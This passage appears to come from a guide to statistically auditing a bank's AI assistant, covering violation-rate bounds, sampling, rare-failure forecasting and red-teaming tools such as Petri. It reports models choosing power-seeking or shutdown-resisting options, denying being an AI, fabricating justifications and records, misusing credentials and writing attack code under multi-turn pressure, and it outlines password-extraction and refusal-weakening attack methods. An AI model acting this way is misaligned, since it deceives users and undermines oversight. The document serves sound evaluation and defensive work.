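An auditor can also use the rule to plan a test. To show that a rate lies below some limit, the auditor needs a number of violation-free cases equal to about three divided by that limit. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives 2,995 error-free cases as the requirement for a limit of 0.1%. It proposes that software should process financial documents automatically only if the upper bound for each kind of critical error stays below a limit the process owner has set. All these figures also assume that the judge recognizes every violation. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles.

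### When the mix of customers changes

The 0.1% bound holds for the mix of conversations in the sample. Suppose 2,850 of the 3,000 conversations were in English and 150 in Spanish, as in the first audit's 95/5 mix. To predict the rate under a different mix, the auditor needs a bound for each language. If both bounds are to hold together with 95% confidence, each can use half of the 5% error allowance, so the auditor replaces 0.05 with 0.025 in the formula:

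- English: 1 − 0.025^(1/2,850) ≈ 0.13%
- Spanish: 1 − 0.025^(1/150) ≈ 2.4%

The auditor then weights each bound by that language's expected share. When Spanish grows to 40% of conversations, the overall bound becomes

0.6 × 0.13% + 0.4 × 2.4% ≈ 1%.

This is ten times the original bound, although the auditor has seen no violation and the assistant hasn't changed. Nearly all of the increase comes from having only 150 Spanish conversations, which were enough to represent 5% of customers but are too few to represent 40%.

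The calculation is slightly pessimistic because it assumes the worst case in both languages at once. Searching instead for the worst pair of rates that would still produce a sample with no violations 5% of the time gives a bound of about 0.8%. The bank can get a much tighter bound by planning for the change. If the auditor had graded 1,500 conversations in each language and found no violations, the bound for each language would be about 0.25%, and the overall bound would be at most that for any mix of the two. The drawback is a looser bound for today's customers, for whom a simple random sample of the same size gives 0.1%.

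Reweighting works only while the assistant's behaviour within each language stays the same, and only for groups that the sample contains. If the sample has no Portuguese conversations, the auditor can only say that the violation rate among Portuguese speakers is at most 100%. If Portuguese speakers come to make up 2% of customers, they add two percentage points to the overall bound, however many English conversations the auditor has graded.

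Kaur's general rule is that a clean test on one population places no limit on violations in another unless something links the two. Srivastava's example of the car in the snow also illustrated this. Kaur compared two public benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. By one measure of wording, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. Kaur adds that the benchmarks may still resemble the requests of real attackers, for which no large public collection exists. For the bank, the link is a sample of its own customers' conversations plus a forecast of how the mix will change.

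### Sampling risky conversations more heavily

Dividing a population into groups and sampling each one separately is called *stratified sampling*. It helps most when the auditor knows roughly where violations happen. Suppose 10% of the bank's conversations mention investing, and the assistant breaks the advice norm in 2% of these but in only 0.01% of the rest. The overall rate is

0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.01% = 0.209%.

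For a simple random sample of 3,000 conversations, the standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true rate) is about 0.083 percentage points. If the auditor instead samples 2,000 conversations about investing and 1,000 others, then weights the two results by 10% and 90%, the standard error falls to about 0.042 points. A simple random sample would need nearly four times as many conversations to reach the same standard error.

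Most of this gain comes from the uneven allocation, and the rest comes from stratification itself. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) explains that stratified sampling removes the variation between groups, leaving only the variation within them. With this kind of design and the larger samples that cheap language-model labeling allowed, Pinterest expected to detect differences in search relevance about ten times smaller than before. For rare violations, the variation between groups is small. In the bank's example it is less than 2% of the total, so an auditor who sampled each group in proportion to its size would gain almost nothing.

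The groups don't have to be accurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) groups a model's answers by how confident the model reports being. The estimate remains valid even if the reported confidence is wrong, because it depends on random sampling within each group and correct weights. The bank could sort conversations with a crude search for words such as "fund" and "shares". If the search misses some conversations about investing, they fall into the other group, where the auditor may still sample them. These misses make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

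An auditor can also reweight a sample after collecting it. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote benchmark questions in different writing styles and found that the rewriting succeeded more often at some levels of difficulty than at others, which could have left too many easy questions in the new set. It corrected for this by weighting each level of difficulty by its share of the original benchmark. The bank could reweight by length in the same way if its logs lost more long conversations than short ones, provided some long ones survived.

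### Conversations that resemble one another

Like McNemar's test, the formulas so far assume that each conversation adds independent information, so reworded versions of one request count for less. Statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ,

where m is the number of conversations in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between two conversations in the same cluster. If an auditor writes 120 requests and has a model reword each one 25 times, m is 25. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the resulting 3,000 conversations carry about as much information as 880 independent ones. If all of them were clean, the bound would be roughly 0.34% instead of 0.1%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends that published bounds come from a model that includes the correlation directly.

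Drawing many answers to the same prompt creates the same problem. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) generated 100 answers to each of 90 prompts for every model, then multiplied each model's failure rate by an expected number of queries to predict how many failures a company would see. If answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.1, each model's 9,000 answers would carry about as much information as 830 independent ones. The bank can estimate an overall rate more precisely by grading one answer in each of many conversations.

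Reports often omit the data readers need to make this correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 test prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. That gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is what users experience. In nine such documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one test with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact total.

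### Many groups and many tests

If the bank tests 20 harmless changes and counts a p-value below 0.05 as a warning, the chance of at least one false warning is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so a change would trigger a warning only if its p-value were below 0.0025.

*PresenceBench* has an example of a difference that looks alarming before such a correction. In one version of the setup, the model was given a policy suited to the user's state, and 6 of 72 answers failed a basic safety requirement, compared with 1 of 72 without the policy. The difference is 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 15.7 points and a p-value of 0.116. *PresenceBench* then applied Holm's correction, a refinement of Bonferroni's that multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest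 by one fewer, and so on. This raised the p-value to 0.579. The result doesn't show that the policy made the model less safe, but it doesn't rule out a large effect either. To find out, an auditor would have to run a bigger test of that one difference.

Upper bounds need the same adjustment, as the joint bounds for English and Spanish did, but the number of conversations needed per group grows slowly as groups are added. For ten languages at once, each bound uses an error rate of 0.5% instead of 5%, and the rule of three becomes a rule of 5.3. The auditor then needs about 77% more clean conversations in each language to reach the same upper bound. For a hundred groups, the rule becomes 7.6. The larger burden is collecting a few thousand conversations for every group in the first place.

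Comparing two versions of an assistant is harder still. By Kaur's calculation, 299 prompts with no violations are enough to show that a rate is below 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an update halved the rate from 1% to 0.5%, an auditor needs about 3,679 prompts per version. That figure assumes separate samples, and matched pairs would usually require fewer prompts.

### Forecasting failures that no test has found

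A sample with no violations does not show whether any refusals were close calls. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

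Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these hidden differences to predict failures at a scale nobody has tested. They call the chance that a given request draws out the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. Most of the danger usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and as a product receives more requests, the worst one it has received gets worse. The method has four steps:

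1. Take a sample of requests and estimate the elicitation probability p of each one.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share S of requests in the sample that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where a is negative.
4. Extend the line to the share 1/n, which stands for the worst request among n. This gives ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and converting back gives p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

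Extreme value theory supports the straight line, because the highest values of many kinds of random quantity approximately follow it. Suppose the bank's auditor finds that the worst request in 100 draws out an account detail once in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴), and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 1,000 tries (10⁻³). The exponent has gone from −4 to −3, so it is three quarters of what it was. On the fitted line, every further tenfold increase in requests multiplies the exponent by three quarters again. It is −2.25 for the worst request in 10,000, a probability of about 0.56%, and about −1.69 for the worst in 100,000, a probability of about 2%. The auditor would therefore expect a large deployment to include a request that succeeds about once in 50 tries, although no request in the test came close to that rate.

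Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both before and after safety training. For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, another model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To avoid sampling millions of answers, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate directly from the model's output probabilities.

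The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the misses were often large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the ten highest scores. How often a method underestimates risk matters more to an auditor than its average error, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

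Another experiment is closer to the bank's situation. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under each one. Some options had the model seek power or resist shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of choosing such an option was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. A company that lets many clients write their own system prompts could use this kind of forecast to estimate how badly the model might behave under the worst prompt. However, multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does in open conversation, and the experiments extended at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the test sample.

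### Why the forecast can be wrong

The method assumes that the test requests and the later requests come from the same population. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast is biased even when this assumption holds, and splits the forecast's error into several parts.

One part of the forecast's error depends only on how many scores the auditor fits and how far the forecast reaches. It makes the forecast too high on average for nearly any choice an auditor would make, including ten scores and a hundredfold increase in scale. This agrees with the finding that the forecasts were too low only 34% of the time. Another part depends on the shape of the distribution. If very high scores become rare faster than the straight line assumes, the forecast is even more likely to be too high, and if they become rare more slowly, the two parts partly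 cancel.

Extrapolation is dangerous when the test sample lacks a whole type of failure. Suppose 0.15% of the bank's messages come from people who claim to be locked-out members of staff, and the assistant often gives these people account details. A sample of 100 requests has an 86% chance of containing none of them. Its ten highest scores then come from ordinary requests, and the line fitted to them describes only how the highest scores for ordinary requests rise as the number of requests grows. The next 2,000 requests will include about three from supposed staff, with scores far above the line. The method's usual tendency to overestimate can't make up for a type of request missing from the sample.

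Schwarzer and Niekum built experiments with this structure. In one, a model was told never to reveal a password in its system prompt, much like the bank's identity norm. Most of the password requests were moderately difficult to resist, and a few came from an automated search for the most effective attacks. In an illustration from a simpler version of this experiment, the fitted line gave a probability of about 35% that the worst of about 2,000 requests would draw out the password, but the actual probability was about 93%.

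By the rule of three, an auditor who wants a 95% chance of including at least one request of a given type needs a sample of about three divided by that type's share, or 2,000 requests for a share of 0.15%. If the bank's staff later discover a type that the sample missed, the auditor should add it as a separate group, weight it by its real share and run the forecast again. Schwarzer and Niekum instead propose fine-tuning the model until its failures follow the line. In the password game, this cut the squared error of the forecast about sixtyfold and left the model's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. But their model had only 0.6 billion parameters, and a bank that rents its model usually can't retrain it this way.

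### Measuring rare risks with fewer samples

Forecasts of this kind need many elicitation probabilities, and plain sampling is an expensive way to get them. To measure a probability of about one in 100,000, an auditor has to draw something like a million answers to a single request. *Importance sampling* needs far fewer. The auditor draws answers from an altered model that misbehaves often, then gives each answer a weight equal to its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one:

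estimated risk = (1/k) · Σ [p_real(x) / p_altered(x)] · h(x), summed over the k sampled answers x,

where h(x) is 1 if the answer breaks the norm and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the altered model leaks a balance in one answer in ten, and each leak is 1,000 times less likely under the real model. In 500 answers the auditor finds about 50 leaks. Each counts as 0.001, so the estimate is 0.05 / 500, or one in 10,000. Plain sampling would usually have found no leak at all in 500 answers.

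Angell and colleagues create the altered model by adding a fixed vector to the real model's internal activity, which makes it less likely to refuse. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the estimates from plain sampling. They also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. Rewording one request to Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the violation rate, which averages over all the ways customers phrase their requests.

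Importance sampling fails if the altered model rarely produces a kind of answer that the real model gives. The estimate is then usually too low, for much the same reason that a forecast is too low when its test set lacks a type of failure. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, adjust the altered model's weights while monitoring for signs of this problem. On one set of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, their method was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. Both models were small (at most 2.6 billion parameters) because the researchers needed events whose true probabilities they could check. For GPT-2, the smaller of the two, 95% of the estimates for the rarest events fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth.

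*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need the altered model. It starts many answers to the same request and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in a violation. It copies answers in the groups more likely to do so and drops some from the crowded groups, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. The estimate is the total weight of the finished answers that break the norm. Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average however the auditor forms the groups, although poor groups make it less precise. If the bank revises its definition of a violation, it can regrade the same answers, whereas an altered model built for the old definition may not suit the new one.

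Pernice and Aranguri blend the output probabilities of a model and a less safe version of it. They measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request at settings where compliance is common, then extend the trend to the original model. With up to 30 times fewer answers, this method was as good as plain sampling at separating requests that Qwen 3 4B never complied with in 100,000 tries from those it occasionally complied with. This only tests how well the method ranks requests, so it doesn't show that each estimated probability is accurate. They also note that the trend is an observed pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

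All of these methods need the model's weights or its internal probabilities, so the bank's provider could use them but the bank probably could not. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only inputs and outputs. It splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If 10% of prompts lead to a fairly long answer, 10% of those lead to a very long one, and 10% of those lead to an extreme one, the chance of an extreme answer is 0.1%. The researchers used this method to measure the probability of excessively long answers from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their prompts come from a mathematical procedure, not from users, and they caution that the probabilities are reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

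### Certifying whole conversations

Most of these methods deal with one request at a time, but violations can build up over several turns. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) introduces C3LLM, a framework that extends the binomial interval to conversations. The auditor specifies a probability distribution over a huge number of possible conversations, draws from it at random, runs the sampled conversations with the model, has a judge mark each one and calculates the exact interval.

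Wang and colleagues studied conversations in which a user tries to obtain seriously harmful information through indirect questions. For each of 68 scenarios, language models wrote questions related to the harmful goal, and the researchers kept 100 of them. They linked questions with similar meanings to form a network, then defined four ways of generating a conversation:

- picking questions at random, sometimes with an added text meant to weaken the model's safeguards;
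- following links from one question to a related one;
- following links to a final question close to the harmful goal;
- adapting to the model, by tending to move closer to the goal after an answer and further away after a refusal.

For each scenario and each way of generating conversations, GPT-4o judged whether any answer in each of 50 sampled conversations revealed the harmful information. Each table entry shows the median lower and upper limits of the 95% intervals across the 40 cybercrime scenarios.

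| Model | Random questions | Adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

The intervals are narrow enough to separate the strongest models from the weakest, but much too wide to show that any model is safe. Even the best possible result, zero harmful conversations in 50, gives an interval of 0 to 7.1%. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,700 conversations for each combination of scenario and generation method. The study also calculated more than 1,600 intervals at 95% confidence without correcting for their number, so up to about 80 could miss the true value by chance. The medians show the typical result well, but the interval for any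 single scenario needs more caution.

The guarantee covers only the stated distribution. On the same 40 scenarios, switching from random to adaptive questions raised Claude Sonnet 4's median lower limit from 2.8% to 19.5%. Neither figure covers an attacker who writes a question that isn't among the 100 or combines them in some other way. The adaptive procedure applies the same rule to every model but responds to each model's refusals, so different models face different conversations. The interval can also be wrong because it comes from a sample, unlike the proved limits that formal methods aim for.

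The bank could apply the same procedure to ordinary customers. It could estimate from its logs how often a conversation starts with a lost card and how often a question about a card leads to one about savings, then generate conversations with those frequencies and grade them for personal investment advice. If none of 3,000 conversations contained such advice, the bound would again be 0.1%. If the bank then put a button for its funds on the card page, more customers would go from cards to savings than the bank had estimated, and the auditor would have to update the frequencies and calculate the bound again.

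## Searching for violations by red-teaming

A random sample seldom contains a rare failure. If the bank's assistant leaked an account detail in one conversation in 100,000, an audit of 3,000 random conversations would have about a 3% chance of including a leak. Auditors therefore also use *red-teaming*, the deliberate search for inputs that make a system break a norm. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues trace the term to the US military, whose "red teams" modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union in the 1960s.

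One confirmed violation proves that the system can break the norm, however many clean conversations the auditor has already graded. To confirm a violation, someone has to check the answer against the written clause and verify that the tester used the deployed system. If the tester used a copy without the bank's filter, the case proves only that the copy can fail.

Red-teaming results, like results from other prompts written to provoke violations, don't measure the violation rate in real use. If a tester gets 40 leaks in 200 attempts, the 20% rate depends as much on the tester's skill as on the assistant. A search that finds no violations doesn't put an upper limit on the rate in real use either, because the rule of three applies only to random samples.

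### Human teams

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, describes four steps that most red-teaming exercises with generative AI share. The organizers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyze the results to fix problems and test later models. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), based on 28 interviews, describes the work as manual and done in teams, without malicious intent, by people who want to find a model's limits.

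Anthropic ran one of the early large red-teaming exercises and published all 38,961 attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack successfully as they grew larger, while the other types of model showed no such trend.

The instructions in *STAR* (2024) suit an audit better than an open-ended request to make the chatbot misbehave. Each tester receives one rule and picks a topic on which the chatbot might break it. Raters then mark whether it did, on a four-point scale from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explain why. The bank could use the same procedure to test the clauses of its identity and advice norms.

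The choice of testers affects which failures a team finds. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, crowdworkers with limited time tended to stay with topics where harmful answers were easy to get, so harder topics may have gone untested. Subject experts usually had more time, prioritized different risks and explored them in more detail. The bank would want its team to include fraud investigators, call-centre staff and someone who knows the legal definition of investment advice.

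Because human testing is slow, researchers have automated it. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) used one model to write questions for the model under test and a classifier to pick out the harmful replies. This method found tens of thousands of failures, including replies that wrongly sent users to real hospital phone numbers. The paper does not claim that the method would find every critical oversight.

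### Petri, an auditor that plays the customer

Many violations appear only after several turns. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, searches for these. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The current version, Petri 3.0, came out in May 2026, when Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit (Mitchell 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

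Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes three roles, each played by a language model. The *auditor* runs the scenario, the *target* is the model under test, and the *judge* scores the result. Applied to the bank, an audit would go like this:

1. The auditor receives a short scenario, for example: play a customer who has not passed the identity check and wants to know whether her salary has arrived.
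2. It writes a system prompt for the target, declares any tools the scenario needs, and sends the first message as the customer.
3. The target answers. It sees only the system prompt, the messages and the tools.
4. The auditor reads the answer and writes the next message, or makes up the result of a tool call.
5. If the conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else. The target keeps no memory of the abandoned branch, but the auditor does.
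6. The judge reads the whole transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on each dimension, citing the messages that support each score.

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* has over 170 ready-made scenarios, a default limit of 30 turns and 38 judging dimensions. Further dimensions assess the audit itself, such as whether the auditor carried out the scenario properly and whether the setting was plausible. Meridian Labs advises users to check these before trusting the rest.

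Petri's auditor can return to an earlier point in a conversation and try again, which helps it find violations but makes Petri a poor way to measure how often they occur. Suppose the assistant fails on 5% of branches and the auditor tries ten independent branches per scenario. About 40% of the transcripts would then contain a violation, although a customer would have the conversation only once. C3LLM draws its conversations from a stated distribution, so its intervals have a definite meaning. Meridian Labs recommends a companion tool, Petri Bloom, for measuring a single behaviour reproducibly.

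In a standard audit, the auditor also invents the system prompt and the tools, so the bank would be testing the provider's model rather than its own assistant. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* documents an add-on that runs the target model inside real programming agents such as Claude Code, with their actual system prompts and tools. The bank would have to build something similar around its own product. Realistic settings also make it harder for a model to recognize a test. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised a measure of how well audits pass for real use from 4.6% to 32.8%.

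### Testing a constitution clause by clause

Researchers have used Petri to test models against an entire specification. They split Anthropic's constitution, which is about 30,000 words long, into 205 testable tenets and ran roughly one scenario for each, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the auditor. Claude then reviewed the transcripts the judge had flagged and confirmed or rejected each violation.

The audit also used SURF on the 55 highest-priority tenets. SURF starts from a description of a failure, such as making up data, and draws a batch of prompts. A judge scores how strongly each prompt produces the failure, and the scores guide the next batch until the method settles on the prompts that produce it most reliably. SURF tests single messages, so it can cover thousands of prompts but misses failures that build up over a conversation.

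| Model | Violations found with Petri | Share of transcripts | Violations found with SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30 of 200 | 15.0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 of 205 | 7.3% | 101 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 204 | 4.4% | 93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 238 | 2.9% | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 205 | 2.0% | 106 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33 of 267 | 12.4% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 of 207 | 15.0% | – |

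The Petri results show a large improvement from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6. The order of the three best models is much less certain. Even if the scenarios were a random sample, the 95% intervals for Sonnet 4.6 (about 0.5% to 4.9%) and Opus 4.5 (about 2.0% to 8.2%) would overlap. The researchers can't say how much of the gain comes from Anthropic's special training on the constitution. They believe this training began with Opus 4.5, and the violation rate had already halved with Sonnet 4.5. Google and OpenAI did not train their models to follow this document, so their models' scores partly reflect different choices about how a model should behave.

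Sonnet 4.6 was the best model under Petri but had the most violations under SURF, and 72% of them were fabricated claims. In one case, the prompt required the answer to end with a monthly deposit of $154.47. Sonnet 4.6 correctly calculated $132.42, then gave $154.47 anyway and made up a justification. This failure would matter to a bank whose customers ask the model to confirm their own calculations. The SURF totals don't rank the models, because the researchers saved money by putting all the tenets of a section into one scoring guide, and the method concentrated on whichever failure was easiest to produce.

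Testing with Petri exposed failures that single messages rarely reveal. Opus 4.6, playing a named customer representative at a financial company, denied being an AI five times when the user asked directly, and admitted it only after she threatened to close her account. Opus 4.5 refused all 150 malicious coding requests in one test reported in Anthropic's system card, but wrote working attack code during a longer Petri conversation. Petri testing found no breach of the constitution's absolute prohibitions by Opus 4.6, although Anthropic's own testing of that model had found one.

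The study's programming and agent tests were small. The researchers repeated the tests for three groups of tenets with the model working as a programming agent that had access to a command line and files. Flagged transcripts fell from 14 of 39 to 6 of 39. Five of the eight transcripts in that drop came from a single group of seven scenarios, and the p-value for the drop would be about 0.07 if the two sets were independent samples. In another test, an agent running on Sonnet 4.5 took part in a simulated social network for AI agents while the auditor tried to provoke it in the comments. It violated none of the eight tenets tested, but with so few cases, this result would be consistent with a violation rate as high as 31% even if the sample were random. The researchers call these results preliminary, and the findings don't outweigh the earlier evidence that adding tools can lead models to break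 rules.

### Searching over kinds of request

A search that refines individual prompts often ends with strange text that no customer would type. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for *categories* of request instead. A category is a plain description such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." If a model often fails on a category, users who send that kind of request will probably run into the failure too.

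Rahn and colleagues started with 1.4 million real user queries from public datasets and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe each in ten short statements about its topic, tone or format. They used these to train one small model to propose categories of requests and another to write realistic requests within a category. For each of 12 principles, such as "The assistant should not encourage or support illegal behavior", they trained a third model to score how badly an answer violates it. A category's score is the average violation score of the answers to 16 requests.

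They then compared two search methods:

- *Category-level reinforcement learning* repeatedly samples categories, scores the target's answers and adjusts the first model so that it proposes high-scoring categories more often. The model that writes the requests doesn't change, which keeps them natural.
- *Query-category iteration* keeps the five worst request-and-answer pairs found so far. A strong model describes what the five requests have in common, and this description becomes a new category. The method then drops some of its statements in various combinations, adds some random categories, draws new requests and again keeps the worst five.

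Each run could send up to 102,400 requests to the target. The baseline had the same limit but used random categories. The table shows the score of the worst category that each method found for the principle on illegal behaviour, averaged over three runs.

| Target model | Random categories | Reinforcement learning | Query-category iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
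| Gemma 3 12B | −2.26 | 2.15 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 30B | −2.73 | 1.86 | 1.27 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |

Higher scores mean worse violations, but the scale has no natural unit, so a score of 3 doesn't correspond to any violation rate. Both methods beat random search in every comparison. Reinforcement learning usually reached somewhat higher scores, but its results varied more between runs on this principle. Query-category iteration needed fewer requests to find bad categories. Rahn and colleagues measured all 12 principles on Llama and three of them on the other models in the table. For the remaining three of the seven models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, they give examples of failures without scores.

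Many of the worst categories contained requests for bad behaviour. To find more surprising failures, Rahn and colleagues added a filter that gave such requests the lowest possible score. They then found, for example, that GPT-4.1 Mini often recommended illegal items when users asked for a list of prison survival tools. Claude Sonnet 4, which should not imply that it has a life history, reminisced about its childhood when users asked in Chinese for a casual essay on the Spring Festival.

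Rahn and colleagues note in their summary of the work that topic, language and format can combine in unexpected ways. Llama was far more likely to predict that AI would rule humanity when asked in Chinese for a chronological list of future technologies. An English-only audit would have missed this failure, which would have become common only if the product gained Chinese-speaking users.

### What red-team datasets leave out

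Automated searches and fixed tests both depend on what their designers consider a failure. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-team datasets and found that they tend to overlook three things.

Red-teaming can overlook the context of use. Twenty of the 22 interviewees saw it as a search through all possible prompts and defined success as breaking the model in many different ways. Those who reused a dataset usually inherited its definition of harm. One interviewee chose mostly requests for illegal suggestions because he considered them more serious than fake news about celebrities. A dataset built on such priorities is unlikely to include a customer's question about whether to move her pension.

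Nineteen of the 22 interviewees worked only on single-turn prompts, although several said that models are easier to break over a conversation. They usually assessed harm to people in general, without asking how a response might affect a teenager or an older person. All 22 had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from other fields on red-teaming.

Fifteen of the interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the study provides little evidence about what large developers do internally. It does describe the makers of public datasets well, and those are the datasets a bank would download.

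Simulating different users could help find violations. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) gave an automated red-teamer different personas. Personas of red-teaming experts raised its success rate by about 45% over the baseline, to 0.16. Personas of ordinary users lowered the rate but produced more varied prompts. A bank that judged personas only by how many violations they found would drop the ordinary users, even though their prompts may be closest to what its customers write.

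### From a discovered failure to a rate

An auditor can combine search, which finds failures, with sampling, which measures how common they are, by turning each discovered failure into a category and measuring its frequency. Rahn and colleagues reason that a category will cause violations in use if the model often fails on it and it makes up even a small share of traffic, or if the model seldom fails on it but it makes up a large share. Each category's contribution to the overall violation rate is its share of conversations multiplied by its own violation rate.

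Suppose Petri finds that the bank's assistant names a fund when a customer says she has no time to read about the options. The auditor first works out which features matter by removing them one at a time, as in a matched comparison. If the failure disappears when the customer is not in a hurry but persists when the language or greeting changes, the category is "asks for a single fund and mentions a lack of time".

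Next, the auditor searches the bank's logs for this category, with a classifier to shortlist conversations and a person to check them. If 120 of 60,000 logged conversations fit, the category's share is 0.2%. The auditor replays all 120 with the current assistant and finds 18 violations, a rate of 15% with a 95% interval of about 9% to 23%. The contribution to the overall rate is

0.2% × 15% = 0.03%,

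or about 30 violations per 100,000 conversations. A random sample of 3,000 would have had a 41% chance of containing none of them.

The 15% has to come from real conversations. The search kept the requests that failed, so measuring on those would give a higher figure. Chance raises it further, because a search that scores thousands of categories on 16 requests each will pick some that happened to do badly, and those will do better on fresh requests.

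If none of the 60,000 logged conversations fits the category, the upper bound on its share is 0.005% by the rule of three. This limits the damage among current customers, but a social media post explaining the trick could quickly raise the share. The bank should therefore keep a record of the category and its violation rate. If hurried requests for a fund grew to 1% of conversations and the assistant behaved as before, violations from these requests would rise to 0.15% of all conversations.

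Developers more often turn discovered failures into fixed tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes giving auditing agents a large amount of computing power to look for misbehaviour that may be too rare to show up in ordinary traffic. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. When a finding exposes a gap in its existing tests, OpenAI validates the finding and builds a fixed test to compare models and try out fixes. Like the Challenging Prompts, such a test doesn't show how many customers are affected, so the bank would also need to know what share of its own traffic falls into the category.

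### The charge of security theater

Feffer and colleagues ask in their subtitle whether red-teaming is a "silver bullet or security theater", the latter meaning a display that reassures people without protecting them. They found little agreement about what an exercise is for, which version of a system it covers, what resources testers get or what happens afterwards. Only three of the six exercises they reviewed led to the publication of specific harmful outputs. They consider red-teaming a valuable broad idea, but they criticize companies and regulators who offer it as the answer to every safety concern.

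As a remedy, they propose a list of questions for organizers to answer before, during and after an exercise. The questions cover the model version and its safeguards, the risk under test, the makeup of the team, the time and computing power available, and who is responsible for fixing what the team finds. The answers would make exercises easier to compare, although a company could answer every question and publish nothing.

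Singh and colleagues, who interviewed 26 people and observed three public events, reply that testing a model through prompts is valuable but too narrow. Red teams in the military and in computer security also examine the organization around a system. If an engineer at the bank deletes a rule from the system prompt, such a team would ask why nobody had to repeat the audit. Singh and colleagues add that people at public events can test only systems that companies have already built, and have no say in their design.

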